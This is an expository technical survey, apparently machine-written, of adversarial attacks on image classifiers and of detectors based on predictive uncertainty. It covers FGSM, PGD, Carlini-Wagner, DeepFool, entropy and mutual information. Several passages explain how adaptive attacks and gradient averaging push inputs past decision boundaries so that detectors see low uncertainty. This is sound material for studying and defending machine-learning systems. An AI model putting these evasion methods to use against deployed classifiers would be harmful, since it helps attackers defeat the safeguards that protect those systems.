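# Predictive uncertainty in adversarial attacks and in their detection

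## Adversarial examples, attacks and detectors

A neural network that classifies images gives each possible class a probability. Measures of predictive uncertainty quantify how unsure the network is of a prediction, using either those probabilities or how much they vary when the network runs several times with small random changes. These measures are commonly used to let a system abstain. For example, a program that reads medical scans can pass the doubtful ones to a doctor. They are also useful in security, because people can deliberately alter an input to make a network err. A defender can treat high uncertainty as a sign of tampering, but an attacker who has the same network can compute the same measure and use it to guide the attack.

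### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", although a person notices no difference. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture.

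The 0.007 is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. The size of a change is measured with a norm. Under the maximum norm, $L_\infty$, the attacker may change any number of pixels, each by up to ε. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_0$ counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm matches human eyesight exactly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at or below 16 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, about 6% of the range, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they notice them at all.

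Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. Suppose a unit multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum grows by more than 10. With random noise of the same size, the changes to the sum mostly cancel out.

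### The standard attacks

An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants the network to predict any wrong class, and targeted if the attacker picks a specific class $t$. Five attacks recur in the research on uncertainty, and all of them use gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the input so that a quantity rises fastest. This quantity is usually the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose true class is $y$. The loss is large when the network gives $y$ a low probability.

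The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method is crude but still works well on undefended networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a 0–1 scale to make one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The network's top probability is therefore a poor way to detect attacks, which is a large part of why defenders sought better measures of uncertainty.

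Kurakin and colleagues repeat the step with a smaller size α and clip the result after each one, so that no pixel strays more than ε from its original value. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_i, y))\big), \qquad x'_0 = x$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the same kind of step and then projects the result back onto the set of allowed inputs. Under the maximum norm, this projection is the same as clipping, so the practical difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the budget and is often run from many such points. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rises and soon levels off, and that runs from 100,000 different starting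 points around one image ended at very similar losses.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that does the job. With $Z(x')_i$ for the network's raw score for class $i$, before the scores become probabilities, it solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

A search over the constant $c$ balances the size of the change against success. The parameter κ lets the attacker choose how confident the error is, by setting how far the target class's logit must lead the runner-up's. At κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's default, the target barely leads, so its probability is at most about one half. A lead of 5 makes the target about 148 times ($e^5$) as probable as the runner-up, which in a ten-class problem means a probability of at least 94%.

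DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also searches for a minimal change to the input. If a two-class model were linear, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the classes would be $r = -f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. Real networks are nonlinear, so the algorithm makes a linear approximation at the current point, takes the corresponding step and repeats until the label changes. In the paper's tests, the changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

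### Where each attack stops

The decision boundary is the surface in input space where two classes tie for the highest probability. Attacks differ considerably in how far past it they move an input.

| Attack | Stopping rule | Where the input ends |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | First change of label, then 2% further | Just past the boundary |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Smallest change that gives the target class | Just past the boundary |
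| BIM-A | First wrong label | Just past the boundary |
| FGSM | One step of size ε | Wherever the step lands, sometimes short of the boundary |
| BIM-B and PGD | A fixed number of steps | Usually far past the boundary |
| Carlini-Wagner, large κ | Target class leads by κ | As far past as the attacker chose |

*Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) uses the names BIM-A and BIM-B. The two attacks use the same algorithm and differ only in when they stop. A paper that reports results "against BIM" without specifying which one omits information the reader needs.

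Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, show that an adversarial image's distance from the class boundary affects how a detector can recognise it. They attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and tracked two measurements during the attack: how much the network's output changed when they added random noise, and how many gradient steps it took to push the image into another class. A plain attack left images close to the boundary, where noise changed the output strongly, and that alone separated them from clean photographs. They then changed the attack so that its images would withstand noise. After about 100 steps the noise measurement overlapped with that of clean photographs, but the images now lay deep inside the wrong class and took unusually many steps to leave it. Clean photographs also sit near a boundary,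 but noise rarely carries them over it because few directions lead across. Nearness to a boundary is therefore not enough to identify an attack, and a detector tuned on adversarial examples near a boundary may miss those far from it.

Attackers have another reason to push inputs well past the decision boundary. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares minimum-distance attacks with attacks that seek the most confident error the budget allows, and finds that confident errors tend to transfer better to other models but require larger changes. Seeking very high confidence can also make an attack easier to detect. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) examines the Carlini-Wagner attack on classifiers that model how the images of each class are distributed. The attack first crosses into the target class by a margin that κ sets, then shrinks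 the change while staying inside the class. At very high κ, it reached the required confidence only far outside the distribution of real images, where detection was almost perfect. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) notes that the search can also drift into a region with no training data, where the input may not evade the classifier.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. Because black-box attackers can't compute the target's gradients directly, they often train a surrogate model, attack it, and hope the resulting inputs also fool the target.

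A detector is a rule that labels an input clean or adversarial, often by comparing a score with a threshold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) classify attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the network alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the network and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, and so works through a surrogate. On an undefended MNIST network, their white-box attack needed an average $L_2$ change of 2.05, while working through a surrogate with separate training data took a larger change, 5.1, for a 98% success rate.

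An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. It usually adds a term to the attack's loss that is large when the detector would flag the input. If the detector flags any input whose uncertainty $U(x')$ exceeds a threshold τ, the obvious term is $\max(U(x') - \tau,\, 0)$. Obvious choices often work poorly, and Carlini and Wagner report that they can make a defence look much stronger than it is, because gradient descent performs badly on terms that vary over several orders of magnitude. A failed adaptive attack is therefore fairly weak evidence for a defence, unless the attacker tried hard to make it succeed.

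### Attacking a model with random outputs

Many uncertainty measures need a network whose output varies from run to run. In MC dropout, for instance, the defender runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. This seems to leave the attacker without a fixed target, because a gradient from one run is computed on one thinned-out version of the network and the next run uses another.

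The remedy is to average. Write $F_r$ for the network under the random setting $r$. At each step the attacker draws $K$ settings, computes the gradient of the attack loss $\ell$ for each, and moves along the mean:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'}\, \ell\big(F_{r_k}(x')\big)$$

This estimates the gradient of the expected loss, so it favours changes that work under most settings over changes that work under only one. The attack takes $K$ times as much computation but is otherwise ordinary. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) applies the idea, which it calls expectation over transformation (EOT), to random transformations of the image, to make objects that remain adversarial when the viewpoint changes. Carlini and Wagner used a similar method against dropout. They sampled $K$ thinned networks, held them fixed, and averaged the loss over them. If every thinned network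 gives the same wrong answer with similar probabilities, the outputs vary little between runs, so the attack lowers the uncertainty score as well as causing the error.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

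The AUC is convenient but can mislead. A detector that scores the strangest 10% of clean images above every adversarial example, and the other 90% below every one, has an AUC of 0.9 but catches nothing at any false positive rate under 10%. Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and warn against reporting accuracy alone. The choice of inputs also matters. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, include images with random noise among the negatives, which makes the test harder because a detector that reacts to any disturbance will wrongly flag them. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce "adversarial", including those that the network still classifies correctly, so what counts as a positive may differ between papers.

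When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its true and false positive rates are good. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 10 of them are adversarial. A detector with a 95% true positive rate catches 9 or 10. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Its accuracy (99.0%) is lower than that of a detector that never flags anything (99.9%). For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.1%. This problem doesn't show up in an experiment that pairs each clean image with an adversarial copy. With 5,000 of each, the same detector catches 4,750 adversarial images and raises 50 false alarms.

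Feinman and colleagues proposed using the variance of a network's predictions across dropout runs as a sign that an input is adversarial. Four years later, Tuna and colleagues used the gradient of this kind of variance to change inputs so that the variance increased and the network made errors. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the variance, so both attackers and defenders can use it. It helps a defender only if its values on an attacker's inputs are rare among clean inputs, and the attacker has some control over those values.

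## Measures of predictive uncertainty

The variance that Feinman and colleagues used is one of five measures that recur in work on attacks and detectors. The five can rank the same inputs differently, partly because they do not all measure the same kind of uncertainty, so a result for one may not hold for another.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and would not be reduced by more data, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge and would be. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) illustrates the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both, but the uncertainty about the coin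 is aleatoric because nothing settles the question before the toss, while the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary settles it.

For an image classifier, a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 causes aleatoric uncertainty. An image unlike anything in the training set causes epistemic uncertainty, because many settings of the network's weights fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on that image. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, hypothesize that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, in regions where the training data barely constrain the network. If so, a detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty and not flag ambiguous digits.

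Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model and its inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a model uses only one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it also uses a second. Adding the second feature removes uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. However, the larger model takes more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise.

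### Formulas for the five measures

Suppose there are $C$ classes and $T$ sampled models, which may be separate networks or random variants of one network. Model $i$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_{ic}$, and the average over models is $\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ic}$. For an ordinary network, $T = 1$.

The simplest measure is the maximum class probability, $\max_c \bar p_c$, where a low value means high uncertainty. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided, and it compares classes only with one another. *Position* (Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes softmax probabilities (the usual output of a classifier, which always sum to one) as relative confidence. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs must split its probability between the two even when the photograph shows a bus.

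Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040 nats.

With several sampled models, the order of averaging and taking the entropy matters. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, and expected entropy is the average of the entropies. Mutual information is the difference:

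$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} H(p_i)}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

Researchers usually treat expected entropy as aleatoric, since it measures the uncertainty that remains in each model's predictions, and mutual information as epistemic, since it measures how much the models disagree. Smith and Gal describe mutual information as the information that the true label would provide about the network's weights. If all plausible weights give the same prediction, the label provides no evidence for some over others, so the mutual information is zero.

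The fifth measure, softmax variance, takes the variance of each class probability across the models and averages over classes:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}(p_{ic}-\bar p_c)^2$$

Two classes and two sampled models are enough to show how these behave.

| Predictions of the two models | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
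|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Predictive entropy is the same when two models both assign an image the class probabilities (0.5, 0.5) as when one assigns (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Only the measures of disagreement, mutual information and variance, distinguish these cases. However, both measures are zero whenever all the sampled models give the same prediction, whether it is (0.5, 0.5) or (0.99, 0.01), so they do not reveal an error that every model makes.

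### A confident prediction forces every measure to be low

Mutual information is also the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the models' predictions from their mean:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \sum_c p_{ic}\log\frac{p_{ic}}{\bar p_c}$$

Such a divergence is never negative, so $I \ge 0$. Expected entropy is an average of entropies and so can't be negative either, which means that subtracting it from predictive entropy can only lower the result. Together these give

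$$0 \le I \le H(\bar p)$$

Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. Smith and Gal point out that this matters for detection because an attack that raises the probability of a wrong class also lowers predictive entropy, and with it the upper limit on mutual information. In a ten-class problem, if every sampled model gives the target class a Carlini-Wagner logit lead of 5, and therefore a probability of at least 94%, predictive entropy is at most 0.345 nats, out of a possible 2.303, and so mutual information is at most 0.345 nats too. The same bound means that high mutual information rules out low predictive entropy.

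With few samples, the maximum mutual information is lower still. If two-class predictions average (0.99, 0.01), their entropy is 0.056. Mutual information is highest when one model accounts for all of the 0.01 and the rest predict (1, 0). With 100 models, that one model can predict (0, 1), and mutual information reaches 0.056. The maximum falls to 0.031 with 20 models, 0.016 with five and 0.007 with two. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, map these unreachable regions. They prove the shape of the boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more.

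Variance has a similar ceiling. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a decomposition that works class by class:

$$\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ic}(1-p_{ic}) + \mathrm{Var}[p_c]$$

The first term on the right can't be negative, so the variance of a class probability is at most $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$. For $\bar p = (0.99, 0.01)$, this bound is 0.0099. So an attacker who can make every sampled model confident in the wrong class doesn't need a separate method for lowering each measure.

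### Softmax variance as an approximation to mutual information

Detectors used softmax variance before anyone had a good account of why it worked, and Smith and Gal call it ad hoc. They then show that it approximates mutual information. Writing out the entropies gives

$$I = \sum_c\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ic}\log p_{ic} - \bar p_c\log\bar p_c\Big)$$

Near $p = 1$, the logarithm is close to $p - 1$. With that substitution each term $p\log p$ becomes $p^2 - p$. The linear parts cancel, because the average of $p_{ic}$ over the models is $\bar p_c$, and what remains is

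$$I \approx \sum_c\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ic}^2 - \bar p_c^2\Big) = \sum_c \mathrm{Var}[p_c]$$

This is the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes, and the factor makes no difference when a detector only ranks inputs.

In the last row of the table, both class probabilities vary by 0.1 around their means, so each has variance 0.01 and the sum is 0.020. The exact mutual information is 0.032. The approximation has the right order of magnitude but is more than a third too low, because $p - 1$ approximates $\ln p$ poorly when $p$ is small (at $p = 0.1$, $p - 1$ is −0.9 and $\ln p$ is −2.3).

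Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, get closer by expanding the entropy around the average prediction. The second derivative of entropy with respect to $p_c$ is $-1/p_c$, which leads to

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_c]}{\bar p_c}$$

For the same pair this gives ½(0.01/0.8 + 0.01/0.2) = 0.031. Toure and Stephens divide by $T-1$ when they estimate the variance, which would double the figure for two samples but hardly changes it for the 30 they use. The two approximations coincide when two classes are equally likely on average. They differ as the prediction becomes confident, because the second formula gives an unlikely class much more weight.

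Summed variance and mutual information can rank pairs of predictions in opposite orders. The predictions (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.02) have a summed variance of 0.0002 and a mutual information of 0.0070. For (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), both measures are 0.0050. The second pair is therefore 25 times as uncertain as the first by variance, but less uncertain by mutual information.

Researchers disagree about which ranking is better. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when the average of a set of predictions shifts but their spread does not change. Variance meets this requirement, but mutual information violates it. Toure and Stephens defend the violation because a measure that ignores the average will nearly vanish for rare classes, even when the models differ sharply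 about them. Models often make confident predictions on adversarial examples, so the choice of measure probably matters more for detecting them than the phrase "leading term" suggests.

### Where the sampled models come from

Of these measures, only maximum probability and entropy are useful with a single fixed network, because its mutual information and variance are always zero. In Bayesian terms, the sampled models should be draws from the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. No one can compute the posterior exactly for a large network. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey the approximations. They separate the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarises them, because most combinations of the two are possible.

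MC dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, is the easiest to set up. Dropout was designed to prevent overfitting during training, but MC dropout leaves it on afterwards and treats each forward pass as a sample. It needs no extra training if the network already has dropout layers. However, the samples all stay close to one solution, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The measured uncertainty also depends on the dropout rate, so two defenders who use the same architecture with different rates can get quite different scores.

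A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained independently from different random initial weights. The networks usually reach different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. This is the leading explanation for why ensembles tend to give better uncertainty estimates than the other methods when the data change. Five members are common, and adding more brings diminishing returns. It is less clear whether the members count as samples from a posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity that requires random parameters. Some researchers reply that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average by covering several peaks of the posterior.

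Variational Bayesian networks learn a distribution for every weight. In the common version, Bayes by Backprop, this is a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, so the network has twice as many parameters. The network draws a new set of weights for each prediction. As with MC dropout, the samples are usually close to a single solution.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Exact Gaussian processes scale poorly, so the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces only the last layer of a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process. It also constrains the earlier layers so that inputs far apart in image space stay far apart inside the network. SNGP outputs a distribution over logits, which a formula converts into class probabilities without sampling.

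| Method | Training cost | Forward passes per prediction | What the defender stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | One network | $T$ (Smith and Gal use 20) | One network |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ networks | $M$, often 5 | $M$ networks |
| Variational Bayesian network | About twice one network | $T$ | One network with twice the parameters |
| SNGP | One network, plus the constraint | 1 | One network with a modified last layer |

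The number of samples affects the score as well as the computing time. Christensen and colleagues show that an estimate of mutual information from a finite sample is too low on average, and that the gap shrinks as the sample grows. The estimate also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of samples, whichever is smaller. A five-member ensemble therefore never scores above 1.609 nats, even on a problem with 1,000 classes, where entropy can reach 6.908. A defender who sets a threshold with 100 dropout passes and then runs only 10 to save time changes the detector, because the scores will be lower on average.

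Toure and Stephens concluded that the method used to approximate the posterior may matter as much as the choice of uncertainty measure. They compared measures on retinal scans, unfamiliar images and data with wrong labels, and found that the quality of the approximation affected the results at least as strongly as the measure did.

### Gradients with respect to the input

An attacker who wants to raise or lower a measure needs its derivative with respect to each pixel, which backpropagation can compute for all five measures. Softmax probabilities are smooth functions of the logits and never exactly zero, so their logarithms are in principle always finite. Maximum probability is differentiable everywhere except on the decision boundary.

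For mutual information and softmax variance, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_c \log\frac{p_{ic}}{\bar p_c}\,\nabla_x p_{ic}, \qquad \nabla_x\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{2}{CT}\sum_i\sum_c (p_{ic}-\bar p_c)\,\nabla_x p_{ic}$$

Both expressions weight each model's gradient by how far that model departs from the average. When all the models agree, the weights are zero and so is the gradient. An attacker who starts from a clean image with nearly unanimous predictions therefore gets little information about how to create disagreement. This hinders the attacker but offers little protection. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient don't depend on its size unless it is so small that rounding error dominates, and a random starting point can move the image away from exact agreement.

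The sampling methods don't stop an attacker from computing gradients either. An ensemble's members are fixed, SNGP's formula is differentiable, and averaging over random draws, as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout, also works against variational networks. A ten-step attack on a 20-sample model takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while the defender needs 20 forward passes to score the result.

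Some other measures lack a useful gradient. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one, vote entropy, which is computed from the number of models that pick each class. Small changes to the input usually leave every vote unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker with access to the underlying probabilities can optimize mutual information or variance instead, which will usually change the votes as well.

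### Disputes over the epistemic part

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict when it should measure ignorance. Suppose that in a two-class problem the sampled models' probabilities for one class are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing. Mutual information is then 0.28 bits (0.19 nats). If instead half the models give that class a probability of 0 and half give it a probability of 1, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit (0.69 nats), even though only two probabilities are still considered possible.

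*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) questions whether the even spread should score higher, and attributes the differences between measures to the choice of function used to evaluate predictions. For a detector, what a measure is called matters less, since conflict between models could still be a good sign of an attack. But the objection does undermine the common inference that low mutual information means the network has seen enough similar data.

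A second objection is that expected entropy depends on how much the models have learned as well as on the ambiguity of the data. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Expected entropy fell as the share grew, even though the photographs were no less ambiguous. In another test they shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed, but the ensembles' mutual information stayed almost constant and very low. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a similar 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance once the data contain a fair amount of real ambiguity.

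Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters and found that mutual information's share of predictive entropy fell as the networks grew, to roughly 20% in the largest. They link part of the fall to the ceiling for confident predictions, and found that the fall was smaller with larger ensembles. They also withheld three classes from training and tested which measure best recognised images of them. Expected entropy often did better than mutual information, although theory favours mutual information for this task. Detection improved overall with network size, but an advantage for mutual information on a small network may not hold on a large one.

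Pairwise measures are one proposed way to avoid the limit that predictive entropy places on mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the expected pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares each model with every other model instead of with the average. It is at least as large as mutual information and has no upper limit. Suppose one model gives (0.98, 0.02) and another gives the second class a probability of one in ten million. The average prediction is about (0.99, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.056. Mutual information is only 0.007, but the pairwise measure is 0.061, which exceeds the entropy. Sensitivity to tiny probabilities also makes the measure unstable, since one such probability in a class that hardly matters can dominate the score.

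## How uncertainty changes as an input is pushed towards a wrong class

A successful attack raises the loss throughout, but uncertainty often rises only until the input reaches the decision boundary and then falls. A model with two classes and a single score is enough to show why.

### The path through a two-class model

A logistic model computes a score $z$ from the input and gives the true class, class 1, the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The prediction is correct only when $z$ is positive, so the decision boundary is at $z = 0$. The attacker raises the loss, $J = -\log p$, by pushing $z$ down. Suppose $z$ starts at 3 and ends at −3.

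| Score $z$ | Probability of the true class | Loss | Entropy (nats) | $dJ/dz$ | $dH/dz$ | Entropy above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.14 | No |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 | −0.27 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.58 | −0.73 | 0.20 | Yes |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.19 | −0.95 | 0.14 | No |

The derivatives follow from the chain rule. With two classes, $H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, so $dH/dp = \log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z$. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$,

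$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = -(1-p)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is negative everywhere, while that of the entropy is negative before the boundary and positive after it. Lowering $z$ therefore raises both quantities until the label changes, after which the loss keeps rising and the entropy falls. An attacker who keeps increasing the loss past this point also makes the model look more certain of its wrong prediction.

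A detector that flags entropy above 0.5 nats flags the inputs at $z = 1$, 0 and −1, although the model still classifies the one at $z = 1$ correctly. The detector misses the worst error, at $z = -3$. Any threshold low enough to flag that error would also flag the clean input at $z = 3$, because the two have the same entropy.

The detector flags scores between −1.39 and 1.39, the points at which the more likely class has a probability of about 80%. Starting from a score of 3, the attacker has to lower it by 3 to cause an error and by 4.39 to escape detection as well. If the score is linear in the input, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, escaping detection takes a perturbation about 46% larger than causing the error. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so this detector would flag its result, but a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 1.4 would escape detection.

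*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) reports much the same rise and fall in entropy as Smith and Gal's other paper from that year. Gal and Smith attacked an ordinary network that classifies synthetic handwritten digits. They used the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM that carries part of each step's direction over into the next. At ε = 0.1 the attack changed 52% of the labels, and the average entropy of the attacked images was 0.45. At ε = 0.2 it changed 97%, and the average entropy was 0.03, lower than for images with random noise of the same size (0.08).

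### Why disagreement might still reveal an attack

The logistic model has one fixed set of weights. A defender who samples several models can also measure whether they disagree, and this disagreement does not necessarily change in the same way as the logistic model's uncertainty when an input is pushed towards a wrong class.

Suppose two sampled models give a clean input scores of 2.5 and 3.5, for a mutual information of 0.006 nats. An attack then lowers the average score from 3 to −3. If the new scores are −3.5 and −2.5, mutual information is again 0.006 and gives the defender no sign of the attack. If they are −6 and 0, mutual information is 0.21 and predictive entropy is 0.56, so even the detector with the 0.5 threshold flags the input. The outcome depends on whether the models' scores move apart as the attack proceeds.

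The argument that adversarial examples produce high predictive uncertainty has three premises: the examples lie far from the training data, models drawn from an exact Bayesian posterior make different predictions there, and practical approximations such as dropout reproduce those differences. If any premise fails, some attacks may still produce high uncertainty, but a defender has no general reason to expect it.

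### Distance from the training data

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Researchers often picture this part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. If so, a small push in a direction unrelated to real images should move an image off the surface. Testing this directly requires knowing how probable each image is, and nobody knows that for photographs.

Gal and Smith avoided the problem by generating digit images whose probability density they knew. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, to describe each MNIST digit with two numbers. They then placed a small Gaussian on the code of each 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 samples from the resulting distribution into images. When they attacked a standard classifier, the density of the images fell on average as the images became adversarial, even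 while they still resembled the originals.

However, adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold. Gal and Smith describe an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one for each class. They then searched the spheres' surfaces for errors and found some, although the data cover each surface evenly. Gal and Smith reply that the network was not built to treat rotated points alike. If it had been, one labelled point on each sphere would have determined the labels of all the others. That approach works for spheres, but nobody can list all the transformations that leave a photograph's label unchanged.

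Whether an adversarial input is far from the data also depends on the attack. Li and Gal (2017) point out in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* that attacks which minimise the perturbation can keep an image near the data. Some attacks on some models tend to move inputs far from the data, but an input does not have to be far from the data to be adversarial.

### A theorem about idealised networks

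Gal and Smith also prove that a Bayesian network can't have adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. The proof assumes two classes, an output $\bar p$ that varies continuously with the input, and training data in which no input has both labels. A prediction counts as confident if $\bar p$ is above $1-q$ or below $q$, for some small $q$ such as 0.1. An adversarial example, in their definition, must receive a confident prediction. The conditions are:

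- Every sampled network gives the right class a probability of exactly 1 on each training input, and on every transformed copy of it that should keep the same label.
- Mutual information exceeds $H(q)$ everywhere except close to those inputs. "Close" means inside a ball around one of them, small enough that the average prediction stays confident throughout. Continuity guarantees that such balls exist.

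For $q = 0.1$, the required mutual information is 0.325 nats. The proof has two steps. Inside a ball, the network confidently predicts the label of the training input at the centre, so the prediction is right. Outside all the balls, predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it exceeds $H(q)$. This means that $\bar p$ lies between $q$ and $1-q$, so the prediction may be wrong but is not confident.

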